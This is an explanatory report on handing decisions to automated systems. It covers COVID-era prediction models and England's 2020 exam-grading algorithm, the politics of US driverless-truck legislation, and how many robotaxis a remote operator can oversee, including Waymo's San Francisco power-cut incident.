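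The new administration withdrew the plan in April 2021. HHS and FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) explains that the database misses many incidents and does not record how often people use a device, so a device with few reports may just be rarely used. For 50 of the device types, HHS had looked only for reports of deaths and ignored injuries and malfunctions. The method was especially unsuitable for diagnostic software, because if a program misses a tumour, the patient may fall ill much later and nobody may connect the illness with the program. Officials also found no evidence that HHS had consulted the FDA.

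### Hundreds of prediction models

During the COVID-19 pandemic, medical researchers built many models to diagnose the disease or predict which patients would become seriously ill, but most were of poor quality. Hospitals short of beds and tests had good reason to want such models, which would only have advised doctors.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed these models and updated the review as new models appeared. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66, of which 34 diagnosed the disease from medical images. They judged all 66 to be at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the data or methods could make a model look better than it was, and recommended none for use.

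Some of the flaws are easy to see. One model predicted severe illness in children from two blood measurements and achieved a perfect score, but its developers had built and tested it on the same 105 children, only eight of whom were severely ill. Another team tested an image-reading model on infected patients from China and uninfected people from the United States. It could do well on that test by recognising differences between the countries' scanners or patients, without detecting the disease.

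More time and data brought only a modest improvement. The final version of the review covers research up to February 2021 and includes 731 models or tests of existing models. By then, Wynants and colleagues were assessing only the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how it would develop. They rated 545 of these at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. About two-thirds had too little data, and more than half had inadequate tests of performance.

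Even the better models did less well with new patients. Researchers often score such models with the C index, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who becomes seriously ill than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In studies at low risk of bias, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when developers reported on their own models, but from 0.56 to 0.78 when researchers tested models on other data. The two ranges cover different sets of models, so the gap does not measure exactly how much a typical model deteriorated.

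Most of these models probably had little effect on patients. Only about four in ten of the new ones came in a form that doctors could readily use. A few were sound, including QCovid, which estimated a person's risk of being hospitalised with the disease or dying from it. In February 2021, the health service in England used QCovid to add about 1.7 million people to its list of those advised to stay at home, and it prioritised the unvaccinated people among them for a vaccine. Doctors could not have assessed so many people individually in time. The model's developers had used the records of millions of patients, and researchers had tested it on other data before the health service relied on it. It came into use almost a year after the first wave, which suggests that a model could be adequately checked in an emergency, but that doing so took months.

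### England's exam grades

In the exam system, by contrast, a statistical model made the decisions. On 18 March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams in England to slow the spread of the virus. Universities still needed grades, particularly for A levels, the exams that most applicants take at 18. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got in each subject and to rank the students.

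Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why it did not simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A-level entries awarded the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Teachers told Ofqual they had mostly imagined how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student with a cautious teacher would have been at a disadvantage.

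The model worked in three steps:

1. It took a school's results in the subject in recent years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students had.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students had usually received an A*, and this year's class of 20 had earlier results similar to those of previous classes. The model would give an A* to the two top-ranked students. The third would get an A, however good their work, even if the teacher had predicted an A*. At a school where no one had ever received an A*, an outstanding student would be unlikely to get one.

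The method does not work for small classes, because the results of three or four students vary too much from year to year. Ofqual therefore used only the teachers' grades for the smallest groups and gave them some weight in groups of up to about 15. This was statistically reasonable, but it helped students in small classes because teachers' grades were generous. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. Ofqual had foreseen that small groups would gain. It could have graded large groups more harshly to keep the national average down, but judged that this would be worse.

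Students received their results on 13 August. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. But the model had lowered about 39% of A-level grades, or roughly 280,000, and raised about 2%. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but an applicant can lose a university place over one grade. In Ofqual's tests, the model predicted more than 90% of students' results to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but that is also a poor guide to how often it was exactly right.

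After protests, the government abandoned the model on 17 August, four days after the results came out. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also dropped the models they had used.

*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that officials had checked the results mainly in aggregate and had done little human review of individual grades before publishing them. The officials expected appeals to deal with any problems. But universities were filling places on the day the results came out, so an appeal that succeeded weeks later might have been no use. YouTube also relied on appeals to correct its software's mistakes, but it could put a video back at almost any time.

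Many people believed that the model discriminated against poorer students. The watchdog thought this belief was a major cause of the public anger, though it noted that the regulators' analyses had found no widening of the gaps between groups. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) shows that the model reduced teachers' assessments more for better-off students at the two highest grades, and more for poorer students at lower grades. These averages do not answer the individual's complaint that a grade should depend on the student's own work and not on what other people at the school had achieved.

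The model used published formulas and did not learn to act by itself, so its failure is weak evidence about the reliability of modern AI. Using it was still delegation, because the formulas determined grades that examiners would otherwise have decided. The teachers' grades were not clearly more accurate, and they inflated results, raising the share of A-level grades at A or above from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. But people could at least ask a teacher to explain a grade.

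The virus did not make a model necessary either, since most German states held their school-leaving exams that spring with students sitting further apart. In this case, the emergency had encouraged delegation but ended up making it less popular. When England cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The watchdog worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models even where they would help.

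### Did the pandemic leave more machines behind?

Most of these examples involve software that an organisation can switch off in a day, but a robot is a longer commitment. If a robot lasts about 12 years and a pandemic lasts two, the buyer must justify most of the cost by the work the robot will do afterwards. Fear of infection can therefore lead an organisation to buy a robot that was already almost worth its price, but seldom one that was far too expensive.

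Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo, economists at the International Monetary Fund, studied earlier epidemics and reported in January 2021 that robot adoption accelerates after them, especially when they cause many deaths and a deep recession. They also found that inequality rose more after an epidemic in countries with more robots. These results are hard to interpret because firms often reorganise and cut routine jobs in any downturn, so they may have adopted robots in response to lost sales rather than infection. The outbreaks of the early twenty-first century were also far less disruptive than COVID-19.

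Figures from the International Federation of Robotics are consistent with a brief acceleration. Firms worldwide installed about 420,000 industrial robots in 2018, fewer than 400,000 in each of the next two years, and more than 500,000 in 2021. Installations then levelled off at around 540,000 to 550,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. Some of the 2021 increase came from postponed orders and high demand for electronics, and China accounts for about half of all installations. The worldwide total does not show how much of the increase, if any, came from fear of infection. If that fear had been the main motive, growth should also have been greatest where workers meet the public, such as in restaurants and shops, but industrial robots work mostly in factories.

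Remote work was a more obvious legacy of the pandemic than automation, and it keeps people in their jobs. Employers that continued to automate after 2021 usually cited labour shortages rather than the need to avoid contact. Many restaurants, hotels and airports had laid off staff and then struggled to hire them back.

### What preparedness plans ask of AI

In plans for the next pandemic, AI mostly helps experts find and analyse information. In October 2025 the WHO introduced a new version of its outbreak-detection system, which teams in more than 100 countries use to search news reports and other public sources. AI helps to sort and translate the material, and analysts judge whether a report deserves investigation. The analysts make that decision, but the software filters thousands of reports and so also determines which ones they don't read.

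Laboratory robots already prepare samples, and newer systems can also choose the next experiment. This transfers a decision to the machine, but a poor choice usually wastes only time and materials. A poor choice would be more serious in a laboratory that handled dangerous live viruses.

Vaccine design is the most ambitious use. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and has supported the use of AI to design vaccine components. In 2020, though, testing and approval took much longer than design. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January, but testing the vaccine and getting permission to use it in the United States took until December. AI could still help by designing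 vaccines in advance for whole families of viruses, though people would run the trials and regulators would decide whether the results were good enough.

Governments have shown little wish to give up the larger decisions. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 states that it gives the organisation's staff no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Countries that will not let an international body make such decisions seem unlikely to let software make them.

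Pandemics are therefore a weaker reason for delegating to machines now than labour shortages, ageing or climate targets. Vacancies and emissions targets put pressure on governments and firms every year, while the pressure from a pandemic mostly disappears when it ends. Governments can also cut spending on preparation. In August 2025 the US government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million.

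A new outbreak could quickly bring back the pressure to automate. In 2020, most offices had no software that could do an absent employee's job. Many now use AI agents that draft decisions for a person to approve. If its staff all fell ill, an office could remove the approval step in an afternoon, much as YouTube did with its reviewers.

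## How different interests come to back the same machine: driverless trucks in the United States

A company that wants to run trucks across the United States with nobody in the cab needs lawmakers and regulators to agree. They may do so because trucking firms say they cannot find drivers, because human drivers cause crashes, or because China is developing the same technology, but few will do so for the company's sake. Between July 2025 and May 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills that would make driverless vehicles easier to deploy, and supporters gave all of these reasons.

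### Coalition, capture and pretext

A coalition is made up of groups that support the same measure but have different aims. A retailer that wants cheaper deliveries and a campaigner who wants fewer road deaths can both support driverless trucks.

Capture means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American trucking became a standard example. From 1935 to 1980 a federal commission restricted which firms could carry freight between states, and the established firms and the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, defended the restrictions. People use a pretext when they argue for a measure by citing a goal that is not their real one.

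All three can look the same from outside, because in each case officials do what an industry wants and mention a public benefit. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the goal's supporters would drop driverless trucks if something else met the goal more cheaply. A retailer would, since it only wants its goods delivered, but a company that sells nothing except self-driving systems would not. That company may be sincere about safety, but its support is poor evidence that its product is the best way to improve safety. Nobody can run this test directly, but it helps to check whether supporters also back the alternatives, and whether they change their reasons when one becomes less convincing.

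### Solutions looking for problems, and bootleggers with Baptists

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why the US government takes up an idea after ignoring it for years. He drew on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s.

Kingdon described three "streams" that develop largely independently. In the first, people in government come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis or a striking new statistic. In the second, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years and without any particular problem in mind. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. An idea has its best chance of being adopted when the three come together in a "policy window". A disaster or an election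 can open one, and some open on schedule when a programme is due for renewal. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then attach their solution to whatever problem people are worried about. Supporters of urban public transport, for instance, presented it first as a cure for traffic jams, then air pollution and later energy shortages.

Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, was more interested in who supports a rule. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its title from laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The two groups did not have to cooperate, and politicians could please both while mentioning only the Baptists. Yandle had begun his career assuming that regulators imposed needless costs by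 mistake, but he came to think that some of a rule's supporters wanted many of those costs.

Yandle's theory is about restrictions, which help the bootleggers by shutting out competitors. Bills that permit driverless trucks mostly remove restrictions, so his theory fits them less well than Kingdon's does.

### Three bills

The earliest bill, the U.S. Congress' *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), would have given the industry the most freedom. Introduced by Republican congressman Vince Fong of California in July 2025, it would let trucks travel between states with no driver on board or operating remotely. It covers "Level 4" systems, which can drive without human intervention under defined conditions, such as on certain roads, and "Level 5" systems, which can do so anywhere. The bill would exempt these trucks from rules that make sense only for people, such as those on working hours and drug tests,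 and prohibit regulations that unduly burden their operators. It sets no safety standard for the driving system.

The bill distinguishes a remote driver, who can operate the truck, from a remote assistant, who only offers information or advice when a situation is unclear to the system. With a remote assistant, the system still makes the decision, which reverses the usual arrangement of a machine advising a person.

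The second bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, covers self-driving vehicles more generally. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that it would establish safety standards, override state laws and let manufacturers leave out the steering wheel. A manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. States could then no longer restrict the vehicle, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

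The third, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a five-year, $580 billion plan for roads, bridges and public transport, with a few pages on driverless trucks. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the transport department would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would have to show, again through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers.

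| | AMERICA DRIVES Act | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act (truck provisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | No specific requirement | Manufacturer's safety case | Manufacturer's safety case |
| People | None needed on board or as remote drivers | Vehicles may lack manual controls | Required on board for some loads; remote staff need truck licences |
| State laws | Overrides those that require a person on board | Overrides restrictions on vehicles with a valid safety case | Department may override some, one at a time |
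| Furthest stage | Sent to committee; parts went into the BUILD bill | Passed a subcommittee, 12–11 | Passed a committee, 62–2 |

The two votes in the last row don't reliably show that driverless trucks are far more popular than driverless vehicles in general, because members of the transport committee were voting on a bill for $580 billion of public works. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, describes such bills as compromises in which everyone gives up their own priorities to keep the funding coming. A member who wants a bridge may accept driverless trucks without having any view on them, an exchange political scientists call logrolling. The bills and committees also differed, so the votes don't show how much each factor mattered. But Energy and Commerce, the committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act, had still not reached agreement between the parties in June.

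Fong's supporters got less than his announcement suggests. The Office of Congressman Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026) lists provisions that closely follow his 2025 bill, including the exemption from working-hours rules and a federal framework over state laws. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes much narrower powers over the states. The transport department could set aside a state's rule only if it went beyond federal rules and either had no safety benefit, conflicted with federal rules or unreasonably burdened trade between states. The department has rarely used this power for ordinary trucks.

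None of the three is law. Davis wrote in November 2026 that the full House had never debated or voted on the BUILD bill and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress begins in January, when all unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control the House. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, who helped negotiate the bill and will probably chair the transport committee, has said he will not start from scratch. The truck provisions may therefore return in some form.

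Companies are already putting self-driving trucks on the road without waiting for a new federal law, although one would give the industry more certainty. Federal regulators concluded in 2018 that their rules did not require a human driver, and Fong's office counts 35 states that allow some testing or deployment. Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* reports that Aurora, one of the main developers, planned to have more than 200 self-driving trucks by the end of 2026. The chief executive of Kodiak AI, another developer, wants one national standard, but Trucking Dive notes that differing state rules have not slowed the company's expansion. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported in October that the transport department is also updating its own rules.

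### Why the supporters came together

Driverless trucks fit Kingdon's account closely. Engineers had developed the technology over many years, and its advocates offered it as a solution to several problems. When Fong introduced his bill, he said America was falling behind Europe and China and that trucking firms were short of drivers. In FreightWaves' *Fong bill*, an Aurora executive says the bill would help the country "win the AI race". Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act stressed human error on the roads.

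The policy window opened on schedule because the existing highway law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 and Congress wanted to replace it. Fong, acting as a policy entrepreneur, got a version of his proposal into the replacement. The November election then changed the politics, but roads still need funding, and another window will open when Congress returns to highway legislation.

The industry can make its case without mentioning a driver shortage. In its *AVIA BUILD America 250 Letter* (2026), the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a group of companies that develop and use driverless vehicles, cites China's ambitions, lower costs, road safety and an official forecast that American freight will grow by 50% by 2050. More freight may well require more drivers, but the association never claims that drivers are scarce. This suggests that the developers would want the same law even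 if drivers were plentiful, though it doesn't prove that the shortage argument is a pretext.

Others in the coalition seem more willing to take a cheaper route to their goals. The association's members include Amazon and UPS, which would presumably use whatever moves parcels most cheaply. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, has long campaigned to let drivers under 21 cross state lines, so driverless trucks are not its only answer to a driver shortage. Its president told senators in July 2025 that fully autonomous trucks were 10 to 15 years away, which means they could hardly have been his solution to a current shortage. R Street Institute's *R Street promotes ‘AMERICA DRIVES Act’ to accelerate autonomous vehicle deployment* also lists the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet among the bill's backers.

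The coalition wants fewer deaths, cheaper freight and enough drivers, which are goals unrelated to AI, but it also wants to win an AI race. Japan's plans for robots mix the two kinds of goal in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that the trucking industry has not simply captured its regulator. Federal rules require a driver to put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes of stopping on a highway, which a truck without a driver cannot do. The federal regulator of trucking companies rejected the industry's requests to use flashing lights on the cab instead, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. By then, the Trump administration had made driverless vehicles a priority. Since the regulator had refused for years and agreed under a new government, it was more likely following politics than serving the industry. Capture could still happen later. Sidley's lawyers point out that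 it is unclear how officials would judge whether a manufacturer's safety case was good enough, and an agency with few experts might come to rely on the companies to decide.

### Are truck drivers scarce?

Fong's office says the country was short of 80,000 truck drivers in 2021 and will be short of more than 160,000 by 2030. These are the ATA's estimates. The ATA compares the number of drivers with the number it thinks freight volume requires, which is not how economists define a shortage. The 2021 figure was also five years old when Fong used it, and it dated from the height of pandemic demand for goods. Demand for trucking weakened from 2022, and in 2023 the trucking company Yellow closed, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

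In a 2019 article for the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco asked whether the market for truck drivers was "broken", so that higher pay would not attract more people. They found that workers moved into and out of truck driving much as they did in other manual jobs, and concluded that higher pay should bring in enough drivers over time. The ATA objected that their figures covered many kinds of driver, while the shortage was mainly in long-distance work for hire.

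Drivers also quit most often in long-distance work. At large firms that carry full loads over long distances, annual turnover has averaged more than 90% for decades. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 drivers has to hire 900 people a year to stay the same size, so its managers will understandably feel that drivers are scarce. But many of those who leave go to another trucking firm, so high turnover is better at explaining constant hiring than a national shortage. Michael Belzer, a labour economist who used to drive trucks, argued in *Sweatshops on Wheels* (2000) that competition after the deregulation of 1980 had cut drivers' pay and lengthened their hours. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, likewise says that the industry's problem is keeping drivers.

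Wasted time may matter as much as pay. David Correll, a researcher at MIT, told Congress in 2021 that long-distance drivers spend an average of about six and a half hours a day driving, although the law allows eleven. They lose much of the rest waiting at warehouses, often unpaid because many firms pay by the mile. The United States has roughly two million heavy-truck drivers, so a shortage of 80,000 is about 4%. Existing drivers could make up for it if each drove 4% longer, or about 16 minutes a day. Faster loading could free up that time without new technology. The estimate is rough because not all of the two million drive long distances.

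Congress evidently knows of other ways to attract drivers. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*, the part of the bill with the driverless-truck rules would also give drivers access to toilets where they load and unload, prohibit predatory deals in which drivers lease trucks from their employers, and extend an apprenticeship programme. None of these measures would close a gap of 160,000 drivers by itself, but the country has probably not exhausted the alternatives to replacing drivers if it still needs a law to give them access to toilets.

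The working conditions of long-distance drivers are a better argument for automation than the driver shortage figures. The job keeps people away from home for weeks, and many dislike it even at higher pay. Driverless trucks could cover the highways while people drove the shorter local routes and slept at home. That would make trucking a better job, if there were enough local work for the drivers who lost the long routes.

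The government has also been reducing the number of drivers. In September 2025 the transport department restricted the commercial licences that states give to certain immigrants. It estimated that about 194,000 of the 200,000 people with such licences would lose them at renewal, more than twice the shortage that Fong's office cites. The department said it was acting for safety, after several fatal crashes. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in November 2025, noting that, by the department's figures, these drivers held about 5% of commercial licences but were involved in about 0.2% of fatal crashes. The department issued a final rule with similar restrictions in February 2026.

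Fong introduced his bill two months before the first of these rules, so the rules do not explain it. It is also unclear whether they have made drivers scarce, because there had been too many trucks for the available freight since 2022. Researchers could find out by comparing pay and the use of driverless trucks in states that issued many of these licences with those that issued few, much as Clemens, Lewis and Postel compared states that lost Mexican farm workers. But any shortage caused by removing tens of thousands of drivers would be a result of government policy, and the same department is making it easier to introduce driverless trucks. The ATA and OOIDA both welcomed the restrictions on licences, although the ATA says the country has too few drivers and OOIDA says it has enough.

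### The opponents, and what the bill gives them

OOIDA calls it "very troubling" that the BUILD bill would let manufacturers certify their own technology. American vehicle makers already certify their own cars and trucks, but against fixed requirements, such as a maximum stopping distance, that anyone with a test track can check. With a safety case, the manufacturer chooses both the claims and the evidence for them.

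Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, defends this approach in Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026). He points out that experts have not yet agreed on what a driverless vehicle should be able to do or how to test it, so a fixed standard written today might measure the wrong things. This is a good reason to use safety cases, but the owner-operators' complaint still stands, because regulators could require a safety case and also have independent experts check it before a truck goes on sale.

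The Teamsters are mainly concerned about jobs. Their president, Sean O'Brien, told senators in 2025 that he would demand job protections in any law on autonomous vehicles. California adopted rules in April 2026 that let companies test self-driving trucks there, and in August the Teamsters sued the state, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The union says driverless trucks threaten 200,000 jobs, according to *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026). In an R Street Institute opinion article, *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton calls the lawsuit obstructive and out of character for a union that used to adapt to new technology.

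The ATA's president insists that driverless trucks do not threaten drivers' jobs. That could be true if the trucks filled only vacant posts, but no bill would limit them to vacancies, and a company that could save wages by also replacing its current drivers would have no reason not to.

Road-safety and environmental campaigners form a third group. Wilson reports that they say the BUILD bill would weaken truck safety standards and speed up the deployment of untested vehicles. But they oppose the bill mainly because it favours highways over public transport, and they cite a Georgetown Climate Center estimate that its policies would add 14 to 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. People can thus oppose a bill that promotes driverless trucks for reasons that have little to do with automation, just as others vote for it because they want a bridge.

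The committee's bill gives the opponents a good deal that Fong's original did not:

- Remote drivers and assistants must hold truck licences and work in the United States, and time spent monitoring a truck counts towards the legal limit on driving hours.
- School buses and trucks with hazardous cargo must have a person on board.
- Labour organisations get seats on an 18-member committee that will advise on the rules, including how many trucks one remote worker may look after.
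- Drivers and mechanics can receive government-funded training to operate and maintain driverless trucks.
- The manufacturer takes on the driver's legal duties while the system is driving, so injured people have someone to sue.

Unions did not necessarily win all of these. Sidley's lawyers link the requirement to work in the United States to a Senate hearing about remote staff abroad, and think the training money is meant to ease concerns about jobs that had held up earlier bills. They also point out that banning driverless trucks from carrying hazardous cargo could make those loads less safe, if every driverless truck must be at least as safe as one with a driver. The ban makes more sense as a political compromise, or as a sign that lawmakers don't fully trust the safety cases they propose to rely on.

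The bill does not include the job protections O'Brien asked for, and training may not do much to make up for that. If one licensed assistant can look after ten trucks, nine in ten drivers will need other work. A driver quoted in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) wants a person in every cab, but the bill does not require that either.

A rule that kept a person in every cab would be a good example of Yandle's theory. Safety groups would provide the moral argument, while drivers would gain protection from a cheaper competitor. Yandle wrote that workers as well as companies want regulators to shield them from technological change. Drivers may still be right about safety, but their interest in the rule is a reason to judge the argument separately from the people who make it. OOIDA agrees with safety groups about driverless trucks but often disagrees with them about trucks with drivers.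 For example, it has opposed both limits on truck speeds and electronic devices that record drivers' hours, which safety groups support.

The supporters also back a restriction in the BUILD bill, which would bar the transport department and recipients of federal funds from buying lidar from "countries of concern". Many driverless vehicles use these laser sensors to see. The stated reason is national security, and American manufacturers would also face less foreign competition.

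### AI in British energy: a coalition without an opponent

The people who want AI to help run Britain's electricity system also have different aims. Ministers want clean power, lower bills and software exports. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argues that AI can help build and balance a cleaner grid. One of its largest donors is Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell software to energy firms. Since 2025, ministers have chaired an AI Energy Council, where energy companies meet firms such as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI and need a great deal of electricity for their data centres.

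If more power lines or batteries cost less than better software, the coalition would probably split. People who care only about emissions should be just as happy with the cheaper option, but technology companies and ministers hoping for exports would not be. Better software also appeals to people who don't want pylons near their homes, if it means fewer new lines.

No organised workforce has campaigned against grid-balancing software as the Teamsters have against driverless trucks. Some of the engineers who balance the grid belong to unions, but there are few of them, and the grid operator has been recruiting more while introducing software that takes over some of their work. Nobody has told them that the software will replace them. Millions of electricity customers would bear the costs of a mistake, but they have no particular reason to follow how an operator chooses between batteries.

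The economist Mancur Olson explained this difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group whose members each have a lot to lose is easier to organise than a large one whose members each have a little to lose. Large groups usually organise only if they already have an organisation that serves some other purpose. American truck drivers far outnumber British control-room engineers, but many of the drivers already had a union for bargaining over pay, and it could also take up the issue of driverless trucks.

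These two cases suggest, but cannot establish, that coalitions form more easily when supporters don't have to agree on a reason and the people who stand to lose are few or unorganised. Where those people are organised, as in trucking, supporters can still get a bill through a committee by making concessions and attaching the bill to legislation that Congress has to pass.

Several of those concessions concern human oversight. They include licences for remote staff, limits on their hours and advice on how many trucks each person may handle. Drivers had an obvious interest in asking for them. In British energy, where no comparable group is bargaining, such requests have to come mainly from officials and companies that already want the software to succeed.

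## Whether people can still supervise and take back control

The BUILD bill's advisory committee would consider how many driverless trucks one remote worker may supervise. That number strongly affects human oversight, meaning a responsible person's ability to understand, challenge, stop or reverse what a system does in time for it to matter. Oversight is especially difficult for employers who automate because they can't find enough workers, since people who can supervise machines are scarce too. A worse shortage is likely to leave each supervisor with more vehicles.

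### How waiting times grow

Suppose one remote operator serves N vehicles, each of which needs three minutes of help about once an hour, at random times. Ten vehicles create 30 minutes of work an hour, so the operator is busy half the time. Some vehicles will still have to wait, because they need help while the operator is dealing with another one. The simplest queueing model gives the average wait as:

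W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ = N × s / 60

Here s is the average number of minutes that help takes, and ρ (rho) is the share of time the operator is busy. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the average number of vehicles already waiting or receiving help when a new request arrives. It is one when the operator is busy half the time and nine when the operator is busy 90% of the time. Multiplying it by three minutes gives the wait.

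| Vehicles per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait | Wait for the last vehicle if all need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | 57 minutes |

Increasing the number of vehicles one operator supervises from 10 to 15 cuts the cost of supervision per vehicle by a third but triples the wait for the operator. Adding three more vehicles triples the wait again. The operator's idle time keeps waits short, though a manager who sees an operator idle for half the day may think there is capacity to spare.

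The model assumes that most requests are short and a few are long. If every request took exactly three minutes, the average waits would be half as long. The model also assumes that new requests arrive at the same rate however many vehicles are waiting, which is roughly true of a large fleet. If the operator served only these 18 vehicles, the average wait would be about 6 minutes instead of 27, because a waiting vehicle does not send another request.

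Companies can shorten the waits much further by letting operators share the work. If 70 operators shared 1,260 vehicles, still 18 each, the average wait would be less than ten seconds, because one of the 70 would nearly always be free or about to finish. But sharing helps only when vehicles need help at different times. If all 1,260 needed it at once, the last would wait about 51 minutes, the same as with one operator and 18 vehicles.

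Bad weather can cause this kind of surge. During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over by themselves. Yu Fei, one of the company's remote assistants, then spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside, according to KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

### The San Francisco power cut

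On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. This was approval, in the terms used earlier, so cars stood still at junctions when the agents fell behind.

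According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

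SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar figure. Both seem to have reported the number of stops as the number of vehicles. Waymo also pointed out that not all the stops were at dark traffic lights, since some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

Waymo's account of the harm is less complete. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but the company reported only how many exceeded two minutes, so a car that blocked a junction for an hour counts the same as one that paused for 130 seconds. Waymo said it could not speculate about the experience of emergency crews, and mentioned two cars that crews had moved by hand. The city reported more serious harm. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Robotaxis delayed an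 ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. A single car in the wrong place can cause such delays, so the share of stops that ended well is a poor measure of the damage.

Waymo emphasised in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. This supports the view of Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars also got in each other's way. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that staff may have to free stalled cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

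Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests, and now marks areas without power so that its cars request confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that it was adapting them to its current scale. The company says it can bring in more staff during major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it would not say how many it had hired.

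When the fleet became too large for a human check, Waymo's main remedy was to use the check less. That may well be the right decision, since waiting for people was a major cause of the jam. But Waymo's best-known safety figure, 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, comes from 127 million miles of mostly ordinary driving, so it is not evidence of how safely the cars cross junctions without human confirmation when a city's traffic lights are out.

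### How many vehicles one person may supervise

About 70 Waymo agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, or somewhat fewer if part of the fleet is parked. If each vehicle needed three minutes of help per hour, Waymo would need more than twice as many agents, so its cars must need much less help than that. The company says that a typical exchange lasts seconds and that the software resolves most of its questions before an agent answers.

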